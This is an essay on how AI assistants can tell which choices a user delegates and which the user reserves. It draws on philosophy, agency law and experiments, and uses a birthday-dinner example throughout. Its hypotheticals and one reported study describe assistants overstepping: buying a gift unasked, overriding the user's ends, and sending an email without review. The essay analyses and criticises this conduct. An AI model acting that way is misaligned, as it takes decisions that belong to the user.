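# How an assistant can tell the choices a user delegates from the choices a user reserves

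## What does a request leave open, and who is meant to settle it?

When people delegate a task to a person or a machine, their instructions are almost always incomplete. Someone who asks a travel agent for a flight to Lisbon rarely mentions the seat, and a manager who asks for a meeting on Thursday may not name the room. Whoever takes on the task has to settle each missing detail or go back and ask. Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and it has become pressing for the builders of AI agents, which book, send and edit things on a user's behalf. Doing these tasks well depends partly on telling which details the user is happy to hand over and which the user wants to decide.

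Take a user who sends an assistant this message:

> Arrange dinner for my mother's 70th on the 14th. Twelve people, somewhere Italian, not too expensive. I'll also need a card and some gift ideas.

### Five kinds of gap

Most people could start work on this request without asking a question, yet it has many *gaps*. A gap is a detail that the request leaves open and that somebody must settle before the task is complete.

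The user almost certainly doesn't care which table the party sits at. This is *indifference* in the strict sense, where the user regards the options as equally good. The user does care which restaurant the assistant picks, and a bad one would be annoying, but the user hasn't asked to see a shortlist and trusts the assistant to find somewhere suitable. Both the table and the restaurant are *delegated choices*, gaps the user is content for the assistant to settle, even though the restaurant matters much more.

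Now suppose one of the twelve guests has a nut allergy, which the user knows about but forgot to mention. No decision is left to make, because the user already takes it as settled that the kitchen must be safe. The assistant just doesn't know about the requirement. This is an *unsaid preference*, and the assistant could learn it by asking a quick question.

Someone who asks for "some gift ideas" probably wants options to consider and intends to choose the gift themselves. The gift is a *reserved choice*, something the request leaves open and the user means to settle personally, now or later. Asking what they would like to give wouldn't settle it, since they may not know yet.

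The user has probably never wondered whether to tell the restaurant that it's a birthday. Some restaurants respond with a candle and a song, which some mothers love and others would much rather avoid. Whether to mention the birthday is an *unnoticed choice* until someone brings it up. The user will then either not care, trust the assistant to decide, or have a firm preference.

Whether the assistant should settle a detail depends on the user as much as on the detail. If the mother uses a wheelchair, the choice of table matters. A user who loves restaurants might want to choose this one personally. Even for a single user, some gaps are hard to classify. For example, "I'll also need a card" could be an instruction to order one, or a note that the user wants to see a few first. So no list of details that are safe to settle can be enough on its own, and the assistant also has to work out something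 about the person.

### Why people leave plans unfinished

Even a carefully written request can leave gaps, and the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention helps explain why. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it comes up. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. Intentions also help people coordinate with others and with their own later activities. For example, once the user has set the dinner for the 14th, twelve people can keep the evening free before anyone knows what they will eat.

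A planner can usually fix the end first and leave the means for later, and often should. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched a design for artificial agents that have limited time to think, and noted that such agents also have limited knowledge. The world may change in ways nobody can anticipate, so a highly detailed plan about the far future is often of little use. In their example, an agent decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but postpones deciding which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. An intention like this, which fixes an end and perhaps some steps and leaves the rest for later, is a *partial plan*.

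A partial plan already rules out some options. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would do, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules it out. That leaves a cab and a bus, and only then does it make sense to weigh speed and convenience against cost. In the birthday request, "twelve people", "Italian" and "not too expensive" rule out most of the city's restaurants in the same way. The user has said nothing about how to choose among the rest.

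Partial plans also have deadlines. Bratman and his co-authors hold that plans must be *means-end coherent*, which requires the planner to fill them in over time at least as far as she believes necessary to carry them out. She can think about means earlier, but she must do so once the plan is in danger of failing that requirement. The gaps in a single request can have very different deadlines. Somebody may have to book a table for twelve this week, while the gift can wait until the 13th. An assistant that treats every gap as equally urgent will rush the gift for no reason.

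So an open part of a plan may be open on purpose. The user may be waiting to hear what a sister is giving, or hoping that the mother will let slip what she wants. Filling the gap early makes the plan compatible with less of what may happen, as a second example from Bratman and colleagues shows. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy a book, since a credit card will do. An assistant that orders a necklace on the 2nd turns a plan that would fit with nearly anything the sister might buy into one that conflicts with the sister's necklace.

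Bratman's account explains why plans have gaps and why a gap is poor evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't settle who should fill the gaps. The agent on the way to the bookstore will choose the route and the card alone, because nobody else is involved. Once there is an assistant, the same gap can mean that the user intends to decide later or that the assistant should decide, and the structure of the plan looks the same either way.

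### What the user wants and who decides

Any gap therefore raises two questions: what does the user want, and who is meant to settle it? The answers can vary independently, as the gift and the restaurant show. The questions are easy to confuse when both answers favor leaving the choice to the assistant, as with the table, where the user has no preference and doesn't want to hear about it.

| | The user means to decide | The user is content for the assistant to decide |
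|---|---|---|
| **The user has a leaning** | Half set on a necklace, but wants to see other ideas before buying anything | Would rather eat somewhere quiet, but leaves the assistant to weigh that against the price |
| **The user has no leaning yet** | Has no idea what to give, and wants to work it out personally | Has no idea which restaurant would suit, and is glad to be rid of the question |

A clever assistant is most likely to fail the user with the half-chosen necklace. After reading a few years of the user's messages, it may correctly predict that the user would end up buying the necklace. Knowing what the user wants doesn't give the assistant the *decision right*, meaning the standing to settle a matter, regardless of who would settle it best. People can have good reasons to mind losing that right even when the necklace is perfect.

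Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describe people who fit the less obvious cells of this table. They study delegation as one of several strategies people use to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. People often delegate because someone else will decide better. They may also delegate to escape responsibility for a decision, even one they would have got right, so a person can have a good view of the matter and still hand it over. Conversely, people often believe it is important to face a decision themselves even though another strategy would produce a better outcome. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue from examples, such as elected officials who won't give up a decision to people who know more. These examples show that such cases exist, but finding out how common they are would take experiments.

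The same authors treat delegation to trusted people as a continuum from consultation to full authority over the outcome. In the birthday request, the user is consulting the assistant about the gift but has given it nearly full authority over the table.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents check with their users, similarly separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. An agent needs a fact when it asks which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means. It needs permission when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file, and it can need permission even when it knows every relevant fact. By that standard, asking about allergies is a request for a fact, and asking before buying the gift is a request for permission.

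A permission question doesn't fully suit the gift request, though, because it gives the user a finished proposal to accept or reject. Asking "May I buy this necklace?" is better than buying it unasked, but the user wanted ideas.

People also sometimes find the line hard to apply, and they seem to find it easier to tell that an agent should stop than to say why. Three computer science students labeled Pochampally's 156 scenarios. They agreed more on whether the agent should act at all than on which of four responses it should give. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was .543 for the first judgment and .437 for the second.

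### Picking and choosing

The table and the restaurant are both the assistant's to decide, but they call for different kinds of decision. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished the two kinds in a 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people *choose* when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, and they *pick* when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason favors any option. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* illustrates picking with a bowl of seemingly identical candies, from which you may take only one. You would rather have a candy than not, so you take one, even though you have no reason to take that one instead of another.

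A pick can be important, because Ullmann-Margalit defines picking by the symmetry and not by low stakes. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit add that people sometimes pick when the stakes are enormous, because they don't know where to begin or don't want to answer for the result. An assistant should therefore be careful when a user says "I don't mind which." A user who says this about tables is probably indifferent, but one who says it about care homes may well be undecided and not yet have ranked the options at all. Telling these two states apart takes some skill.

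Many decisions involve both choosing and picking. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent picks when reasons fail to single out one option and it must use something else to select from those that remain. An assistant booking a restaurant, for example, might start with forty candidates and choose among them by cuisine, price, and whether they have a table for twelve. If two remain and no reason favors either, it picks one. A user who delegates the restaurant decision delegates both steps. If the assistant asks the user to break the tie, it hands back the one step that a coin flip could settle just as well, unless the user has an unstated preference.

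Options that were equal to the user at first can stop being equal after one is chosen. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options, and that these plans help coordinate what they do later. On Monday, a user may have no preference between dinner at seven and dinner at half past seven. By Wednesday, several guests have booked babysitters for seven. An assistant that then moves the dinner because the user had no preference is relying on outdated information.

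### Open and closed delegation

So far we have looked at these gaps mostly from the user's side. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed the standard theory of how they look to the one who does the work. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) analyzes delegation along several dimensions, including how far the task is specified and how much help the other party gives. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* sets the theory out again a year later. They call the person who delegates the "client" and the one who takes on the task the "contractor", and they treat a task as a pair, (α, g), of an action α and the result g it should bring about.

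Delegation is *closed* when the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out. It is *open* when the client names only a result, or an abstract action, and the contractor has to work out how to achieve it. Most requests fall somewhere in between. "Ring Carlo's at six and book the round table" is nearly closed, while "arrange dinner" is wide open. The contractor has *discretion* over any decision about the task that the client has delegated.

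People leave parts of a delegated task open to save effort, or because they lack the skill to specify more. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress a further cause, the client's ignorance of circumstances. The user can't name the restaurant because they don't know which ones have room on the 14th. The same limited foresight produces partial plans in Bratman's account, but it can lead to either kind of gap. The planner may wait until she knows more, or give the matter to someone who will be able to find out.

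The theory also classifies help by how it compares with what the client delegated. *Literal help* is exactly what the client delegated. *Overhelp* goes beyond it without changing the client's plan, as when the assistant sends the gift ideas and then orders the best one. *Critical help* achieves the result in a different way, as when every restaurant is full and the assistant hires an Italian cook to come to the house. *Critical overhelp* combines the two. In *hyper-critical help*, the contractor acts on interests the client had not considered and gives up some of the result the client asked for, as when an assistant decides the user can't afford a party of twelve and books lunch for four. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, also list *sub help*, which falls short of what the client delegated.

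Falcone and Castelfranchi think that initiative separates a real collaborator from a tool, and that clients normally expect and accept deeper help. If the assistant finds the nut allergy in an old email and warns the kitchen, it has done more than it was asked to do, but hardly anyone would complain.

Falcone and Castelfranchi find that clients object to a contractor's initiative on two sorts of grounds. The first is that it may damage the client's goals, either by interfering with what other people are doing or by not producing the result the contractor expected. The second is that the contractor was not entitled to take it. Falcone and Castelfranchi define a contractor as entitled to take an action when both parties know that the client is committed not to oppose it and not to be astonished at it. Few users would be astonished that the assistant took the table by the window, but many would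 be astonished by a charge for a necklace.

Entitlement is the question of who decides, and Falcone and Castelfranchi say that it goes beyond their plan-based analysis. So they identify the point at which overhelp becomes overstepping but leave open how a contractor might find it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives authority a more central place. Drawing on Castelfranchi and Falcone, it argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting a task into parts, and that it needs clear boundaries. One of the task features it considers is *subjectivity*, the extent to which success depends on preference rather than fact. Highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, typically need a human to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback. Choosing a present for one's mother is highly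 subjective, so this feature correctly suggests that the user would want to make that choice. But choosing a restaurant is fairly subjective too, and this user readily delegated it. Subjectivity therefore seems useful as a hint about which choices a user reserves, but too unreliable to serve as a rule.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can err by *settling a choice the user reserved*, as it does if it orders the necklace. It can also err by *handing back a choice the user delegated*, as it does if it writes to ask which of five trattorias the user prefers, then whether to sit by the window, then whether seven is better than half past.

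According to Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, delegation is attractive because the person who delegates does little thinking in advance and someone else carries the burden of the final decision. Each question an assistant hands back returns some of that burden to the user, even if the question is polite and takes only a few seconds to answer, so a user who has answered eleven questions about a dinner has more or less arranged it themselves.

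Other mistakes belong to neither category. An assistant that never learns of the nut allergy has failed to find out a fact, and one that books somewhere dismal has used poor judgment in a choice that was its to make. The user can rightly be annoyed by either mistake, but has no grounds to object to who made the decision.

Pochampally measures a closely related pair of errors in AI agents. *Under-intervention* is acting where the human annotators would not have acted, and *over-intervention* is failing to act where they would have. The correspondence is loose, because the scenarios concern whether to take one proposed action, not which of several options to take. They do show why both errors have to be counted, since an assistant can avoid ever settling a reserved choice by always asking, or avoid ever handing back a delegated one by never asking. On Pochampally's scenarios, an agent that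 always acted would match the annotators' majority label 46.3% of the time, and one that always asked for permission would match it 47.7% of the time.

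## Why can settling a reserved choice be wrong when the result is good?

Handing back a delegated choice is a mistake because it wastes the user's time. It is harder to see why settling a reserved choice is wrong when the result is good. Suppose the assistant orders the necklace on the 2nd, the mother loves it, and the user admits that they would probably have bought it anyway. It isn't obvious that the user still has anything to complain about.

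The user could still object that the assistant took a risk with a choice worth keeping open, acted on a preference the user hadn't formed yet, spoiled a present that should have come from the user, or had no right to decide, however well it decided. People often treat these four objections as one, but a good result weakens some of them much more than others.

### The price of deciding early

The economist David Kreps worked out the standard theory of keeping options open in 1979. His decision maker picks a menu today and a dish from that menu later. Someone who already knows they will want steak loses nothing by picking a menu with only steak on it. Someone who doesn't know may prefer a menu with both steak and chicken to a menu with either one alone, even though they will eat only one dish. Kreps showed that a person with reasonably consistent preferences over menus acts as though their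 later tastes could turn out in several ways, and values a menu M at

V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s), taking the best dish x in M for each s

Here s ranges over the tastes a person might later have, and u(x, s) is the value of dish x to someone with tastes s, weighted by how likely those tastes are. Under this formula, adding a dish never makes a menu worse, and it makes the menu better whenever the new dish might turn out to be the favorite.

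An assistant that orders the necklace removes the user's other options. To see what the user loses, suppose they are torn between a necklace and a weekend by the sea, and each is equally likely to be the right present. The right present is worth 100 and the wrong one 60. In a week the user will have talked to the sister and will know which is right, but waiting takes 5 off the value.

| Policy | Expected value |
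|---|---|
| Order one of them now | ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 |
| Wait a week, then order the right one | 100 − 5 = 95 |

Half of the early orders turn out well, giving the user a present worth 100 and leaving them 5 better off than if the assistant had waited. But the assistant couldn't know whether its order would turn out well, and ordering early leaves the user 15 worse off on average. So the mother's delight on the 14th is weak evidence that ordering on the 2nd was a good idea.

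This objection depends heavily on the numbers, though. If the assistant guesses the right present with probability p, ordering now is worth 60 + 40p, which beats waiting once p is above 87.5%. If the shop takes returns, the assistant can order now and swap later. This is worth 100 − r/2 if a swap costs r, so it beats waiting whenever r is less than 10. Waiting also helps only if the user learns something during the week. If no news comes, the user still has to guess and loses 5 by waiting, so waiting is worth 75.

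The calculation also leaves out who decides. An assistant could wait the week, read the sister's message, and then book the weekend by the sea without consulting the user. This would preserve all the flexibility but still take the choice away from the user. The whole argument is about expected results, so someone who thinks only results matter can accept all of it.

### When there is no answer yet to predict

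The calculation assumed that one of the presents was right all along and that a week would reveal which. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that some choices don't work like this. In the central cases, she thinks, the alternatives are *on a par*, meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. She rejects three common explanations of what makes a choice hard: that we don't know enough, that the values involved have no common measure, and that nobody can compare the alternatives.

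The necklace and the weekend could easily be like that. The mother would wear the necklace for years, and the weekend would give her two days with her children. The user might learn everything about both and still find that neither is better.

Chang thinks that a person can still choose sensibly at that point. A summary from the University of Oxford illustrates this with decisions about children's medical treatment, where relieving suffering may conflict with a commitment to supporting life. Even when all the other reasons have run out, it makes sense to think hard and choose actively instead of leaving the matter to chance. The people deciding consider how each option expresses the values at stake, and commit to caring about some of those values more than others.

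If this is right, the user partly creates the preference for the weekend by choosing it, so on the 2nd the preference doesn't exist yet. The assistant may still be able to forecast accurately that the user will end up with the necklace, but that isn't the same as reporting what the user already wants. This also distinguishes the gift from the choice between two equally good tables. A coin flip would be an odd way to decide what to give one's mother, though it works perfectly well for the tables.

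Some philosophers reject Chang's account and think hard choices are hard because we can't tell which option is better. If they are right, there is a better option, and a well-informed assistant might find it before the user does. Many reserved choices also aren't hard in Chang's sense. A user who wants to pick the wine personally may already know which bottle they like. The account seems most useful for rare but important decisions, such as which career to follow or where an elderly parent should live.

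Parity is also a strange basis for objecting to a *result*. If neither present is better, the assistant can't have bought the worse one. The user has instead lost the chance to commit themselves, and a person could reasonably ask why that chance is worth having.

### When it matters who chose

The moral philosopher Scanlon gives the most helpful answer in *The Significance of Choice* (1986). He asks why it is often good for people to have what happens depend on how they respond to a set of alternatives. The simplest reason is *instrumental*. Scanlon likes to order from the menu in a restaurant because he is then likely to get what he wants.

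The instrumental value of a choice depends on the chooser's condition and on the alternatives. Scanlon says he predicts his own enjoyment less well when he is drunk or overeager to show off his French. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a better meal if one of them orders for him. An AI assistant with years of the user's messages could likewise choose better than the user. If choices had only instrumental value, the case for leaving them to users would weaken as the assistant got better at prediction.

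But Scanlon also wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though he grants that she would be more likely to get something she likes if she chose it. He wants the present to reflect his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. It will show that he gave up time for it, that he remembers what she likes, and that he had the imagination to find something unusual. Scanlon calls this the *demonstrative* value of a choice. For the same reason, he wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do those things better, and he feels even more strongly about choosing where to work and how to live.

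Choices can have *symbolic* value too. When competent people normally make a decision for themselves, making it for someone suggests that they aren't competent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if it means eating worse, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

The birthday present has a lot of demonstrative value, and the assistant can't supply any of it. The mother gets the same necklace whoever picks it, but if the assistant picks it, the necklace doesn't show that her child thought about what she would like. The user then has to tell her that software chose it or let her believe something false. Getting the user's approval just before paying helps only a little, since approving a present takes much less thought than finding one. The symbolic value is probably smaller, at least unless someone asks where the necklace came from.

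*Scanlon on substantive responsibility* agrees with Scanlon that the value of a person's opportunities matters but argues that he measures it wrongly. It proposes looking at the outcomes the person could reach by choosing, and at how well placed they are to reach the good ones, given how they tend to choose. The freedom to choose a present would then be worth less to someone who always panics at the last minute and chooses badly. That seems a fair point about choosing from a menu, but it has less force for presents, because "a present my child chose for me" is itself one of the outcomes, and the child can reach it only by choosing.

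Demonstrative value doesn't explain many reserved choices. A user may want to decide personally which of two dentists to see, even though nobody will infer anything about the user from the choice. If an assistant does something wrong by booking one of them, the reason must be something other than demonstrative value.

### Having no business deciding

In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on an unusually clear case of a decision that was carried out well but made by the wrong person. Anna Mohr had gone to Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, with trouble in her right ear, and agreed to an operation on it. Once she was unconscious, Williams examined both ears thoroughly. He found the right ear in better condition than he had expected and the left in worse condition than the right, so he operated on the left.

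In *Mohr v. Williams*, Judge Brown wrote for the court that the evidence fairly showed the operation was skilful and generally beneficial, although Mohr claimed that it had badly damaged her hearing. Brown still rejected the surgeon's argument that consent was unnecessary. A patient who weighs the risks and agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further." If Mohr hadn't consented and there was no emergency, the operation was an assault and battery, even without negligence or bad intent. Some AI developers now give their models a similar rule about staying within what a user has asked for.

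Brown left it to a jury to decide whether Mohr had in fact consented. Williams had pointed out that a Dr. Davis, who attended at Mohr's request, heard about the left ear and didn't object. This didn't persuade Brown, since Mohr seemed to have wanted Davis there to calm her nerves and nothing showed that he could agree to a different operation on her behalf.

The first jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial court thought excessive, and a second jury awarded $3,500. The trial court then gave judgment to the surgeon, Williams, apparently because it thought the evidence proved an emergency. Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, reversed that judgment but left Williams free to seek another trial. Lewis noted that Williams had seen an obstruction in the left ear at the start and then did nothing for nearly three weeks to find out its real condition. That delay makes it hard to plead that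 there was no time to ask.

Under Brown's ruling, the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith counted when a jury worked out how much he owed, but not toward whether he had done wrong. This seems about right for the necklace too. A user whose mother is delighted has much less to be upset about than one whose mother is allergic to nickel, but the assistant didn't have permission in either case.

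The court relied on a right to control one's own body, which is stronger than any right to control one's shopping, so we need some reason to think that the principle extends to smaller choices like buying a necklace. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered one in her 2000 account of paternalism, which Cholbi builds on in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016). Paternalism usually means interfering with people for their own good. Shiffrin is concerned more broadly with people who substitute their own judgment for another person's on matters that are properly that person's to control, and so intrude on what she calls the person's "range of agency." This fits the birthday present better than the usual definition does, because the necklace is for the mother's good but the choice belonged to her child.

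Shiffrin describes such conduct as both an intrusion and an insult. Cholbi thinks the intrusion is the more basic wrong and the insult follows from it. This matters for software, because an assistant that orders the necklace may have no view about whether the user is good at choosing presents, so calling its act an insult is a little strained. If the intrusion is the more basic wrong, the user still has a complaint. Cholbi also allows that people can act paternalistically by accident, without noticing that they have put their own judgment in place of someone else's.

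An assistant starts with no authority of its own. It can spend the user's money and write in the user's name only because the user lets it, so if the user hasn't delegated the choice of present, the assistant has no authority to make it. I therefore don't think we need the circular argument that the assistant wronged the user because the choice was the user's, and that the choice was the user's because the user reserved it.

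Standing can't be an absolute barrier. Cholbi treats paternalism as a powerful objection that enough benefit can outweigh, and thinks its weight depends on how deeply the act interferes with the person's own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes *weak* paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends, from *strong* paternalists, who are willing to interfere with the ends themselves. Cholbi considers strong paternalism generally worse. If the user has settled on a necklace for their mother and the assistant orders it from a more reliable shop, it has overridden a means. If it decides that she would be better off with a donation to charity, it has overridden the user's end.

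### How much people will pay to decide

The argument so far has rested on examples, which may only show that philosophers care more about choosing than other people do. Economists have used money to test whether people value control for its own sake. People usually keep control because they expect to do better with it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to exclude that reason and measure how much people still value control.

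In the first part, two people play a delegation game. The "principal" starts with the right to run a risky project and can keep it or pass it to the "agent." Whoever holds the right picks one of two versions of the project. The principal usually earns more from one version and the agent from the other. The holder also picks an effort level between 0 and 100, which sets the percentage chance of success and costs money. Both players write down their choices before they know who will decide.

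The principal also states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to hand over the decision. If his effort meets that minimum, he decides; otherwise, she does. She does best by stating the effort level at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over, because a higher minimum would prevent handovers she wants and a lower one would allow some she would regret.

Her answers define two gambles, one if she keeps control and one if she gives it up and the agent's effort just meets the bar. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), which reports a later repeat of the experiment, gives a worked example. A principal who chooses her preferred project and an effort of 50 has an even chance of 195 points or 75 points after paying for the effort. If she sets the bar at 40, handing over to an agent who just meets it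 gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100.

In the second part, the experimenters present the two gambles again as plain lotteries, without telling her where they came from, and ask for the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. Suppose she asks for 140 points in place of the control lottery and 160 in place of the delegation lottery. In the game she treated these two as equally good, so deciding for herself must have been worth 20 points to her, apart from any effect on her winnings. The lotteries still include the agent's payoffs, so generosity toward the agent shouldn't produce the gap.

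Bartling and colleagues found that, on average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Most principals paid some premium for control. The premium appeared in all ten versions of the game, and it was larger when more money was at stake and when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. This last result suggests that people still care about control when their helper is on their side.

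Ferreira and colleagues studied why people pay to keep a decision. They analyzed 274 principals in France and Japan and varied who would take over the decision: another person, a computer program, or a program deciding on behalf of a passive person. A principal might pay to avoid being subject to another person, to have power over another person, or just to see her own decision carried out. Only the last motive, which they call *self-reliance*, can apply when the alternative is a program and no other person is involved. They compared the treatments to measure each motive.

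| Motive | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from another person | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Self-reliance was the only motive with a clear positive effect in either country. The negative Japanese figures are significant only at the 10% level. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. They also mention an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, in which independence did seem to matter, so how much each motive contributes isn't settled. The main point for AI assistants is that people paid to keep a decision from a computer program with nobody behind it. A user can mind losing a choice to software without mistaking it for a person who is trying to control them.

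Still, the program in this experiment did not act like an assistant. It always chose the project that paid its own side more and picked its effort at random, and the principals knew this. The subjects were students dealing with points, and Ferreira and colleagues call the setting abstract and demanding. The premium also measures what a principal paid to have a decision carried out after she had already made it. She resembles the user who is half set on the necklace much more than the user who has no idea what to give and hopes to work it out.

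### Regret and ownership with real assistants

Two small studies from 2026 come closer to the everyday case. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were finding a tuition deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

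The agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when the researchers asked what had been confusing or risky. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. Their trust in the agent was also lowest for the email, at 3.10. The internship comparison called for more personal judgment, but the agent only made a recommendation, and the students trusted it more on that task than on any other. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email *delegation regret*, in which people accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it hadn't gone ahead without their approval.

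The evidence for regret *despite* a good result is weaker than the name suggests. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email itself. The task description told students to have the email drafted and sent, and one student admitted to having asked for exactly that. This student still wanted a chance to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but it doesn't show that the student minded who decided.

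Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. The 64 usable responses came largely through professional networks and social media and skewed toward well-educated heavy users of AI, so we can't use them to estimate how common any attitude is. They are more useful for understanding what people have in mind when they say work doesn't feel like their own.

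Respondents tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They still felt the work was theirs when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten the result. This supports the suspicion that if an assistant waits to ask "May I buy this necklace?", it is too late for the user to feel the present is their own.

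Respondents didn't have to do all the work themselves to feel that it was theirs. Only 42% said that they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents who had wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw felt strongly that the AI-illustrated results were theirs. So an assistant can do a great deal for the user without taking over, as long as the user keeps directing it. Even a bad suggestion can help. Some respondents found out what they wanted by seeing an AI draft they disliked, which is roughly what we would expect from Chang's account. A bad gift idea on a list can help the user in the same way, but if the assistant has already sent the gift, the main result is that someone has to return it.

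Wei and colleagues also found that the disowned tasks were often routine emails, lookups and formatting that people would rather not do. Losing ownership of those tasks mattered little, and many users would say that is why they have an assistant.

### Would the user have agreed anyway?

Someone who judges actions by their results can accept most of this. If people care about deciding, then deciding is part of how well things go for them, and we should count it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether interference leaves someone better off depends partly on whether we include making one's own decisions in a person's good. If we do, the perfect necklace was not a perfect result, and much of the disagreement goes away.

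The defender will then raise a harder case. Suppose the assistant predicts this user's choices correctly 99 times in 100 and has bought exactly the necklace the user would have bought. The box has a free return label in it, so the user can approve the purchase or undo it. The user has also had a terrible week and was dreading an evening of looking at jewelry. Asking first would have led to the same necklace, but it would have taken the user more time and effort. Insisting that the assistant should have asked seems almost fussy.

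The case for going ahead is strongest here, and I think it does defeat the complaint about flexibility, because with accuracy that high and returns that easy, deciding early should lose the user almost nothing. But a user who would have agreed still hasn't agreed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated the difference with an example. Suppose I didn't know on Monday what my painting was worth, and would have sold it to you for $100 if you had asked. On Tuesday I find out that it is valuable. You can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that I would have agreed on Monday. What I would have said is evidence of my preferences at the time, but only my actual agreement could have given you a right to the painting.

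Hypothetical agreement has a proper use. Brown accepted that a surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger to save life or limb, and that the law will treat the patient as having consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who defend some paternalistic policies, such as briefly stopping a suicide attempt to find out whether the person is depressed, because we would all agree to them if we had suitable knowledge and motives. The surgeon can't get an answer in time, and there is reason to doubt the answer of someone attempting suicide. A user choosing a present can usually answer a text message. If they are on a long flight and the last engraver in town closes at noon, the assistant has a much better excuse for choosing without them, although it would be better to reserve a slot with the engraver.

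Approval after the fact counts for more than a prediction of it, because the user actually gives it. The law of agency calls this *ratification*. A principal can adopt an act that somebody did on the principal's behalf without authority, and the law then largely treats it as if the principal had authorized it from the start. But only an unauthorized act needs ratification. The principal can refuse, and ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of the important facts. An assistant that buys first and counts on approval later is relying on approval that the user doesn't owe it.

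The user who ratifies also faces a different question from the one they had reserved. They wanted to decide what to give, and now they have to decide whether to return a necklace. Suppose they would have preferred a brooch by 10 on the earlier scale, but the trouble and awkwardness of returning the necklace count for 12. They will keep the necklace, and the assistant may conclude from this that it chose well, and perhaps that it can choose the next present too. A free return label reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it, because the necklace is already there and returning it still takes some effort.

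If the user is having a terrible week, sparing them a burden is a good reason for the assistant to choose their mother's present. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's work on delegation shows why people value that relief. But the user can ask for it by saying "just pick something." If they haven't said so or otherwise made it clear, the assistant is guessing that they would rather not decide. That guess might be good for dinner reservations but bad for a present for their mother.

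### When asking is the imposition

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein argues that requiring people to make a decision can be paternalistic, because people sometimes choose not to choose. A doctor might insist that a reluctant patient pick the treatment, or an employer might make every worker pick a pension fund, out of respect for choice. Both override the choice of anyone who preferred not to decide. An assistant does the same when it sends a list of five trattorias to a user who didn't want to choose.

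Scanlon's reasons can also explain why someone would rather not choose. If a friend and a stranger are competing for the same job, he might prefer that the result not depend on him, so that nobody can read it as his verdict on their merits or on the friendship. A user might feel the same about which of two cousins sits next to the mother. Making the user decide would give the seating a meaning that they were trying to avoid. The user's view about who should decide therefore deserves respect, including when they don't want to decide themselves.

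Many complaints about lost choices are also too small to bother with. Brown allowed for this even in a case about surgery. He left the methods almost entirely to the surgeon and did not count an unauthorized touch "in the spirit of pleasantry" as battery. If the user had vaguely planned to pick the color of the card's envelope and the assistant picks cream, little of the case against the necklace applies. The user wasn't going to learn anything by waiting, the colors are about equally good, and nobody will infer the user's character from the choice. The assistant has technically overstepped, but it would be silly to make much of it.

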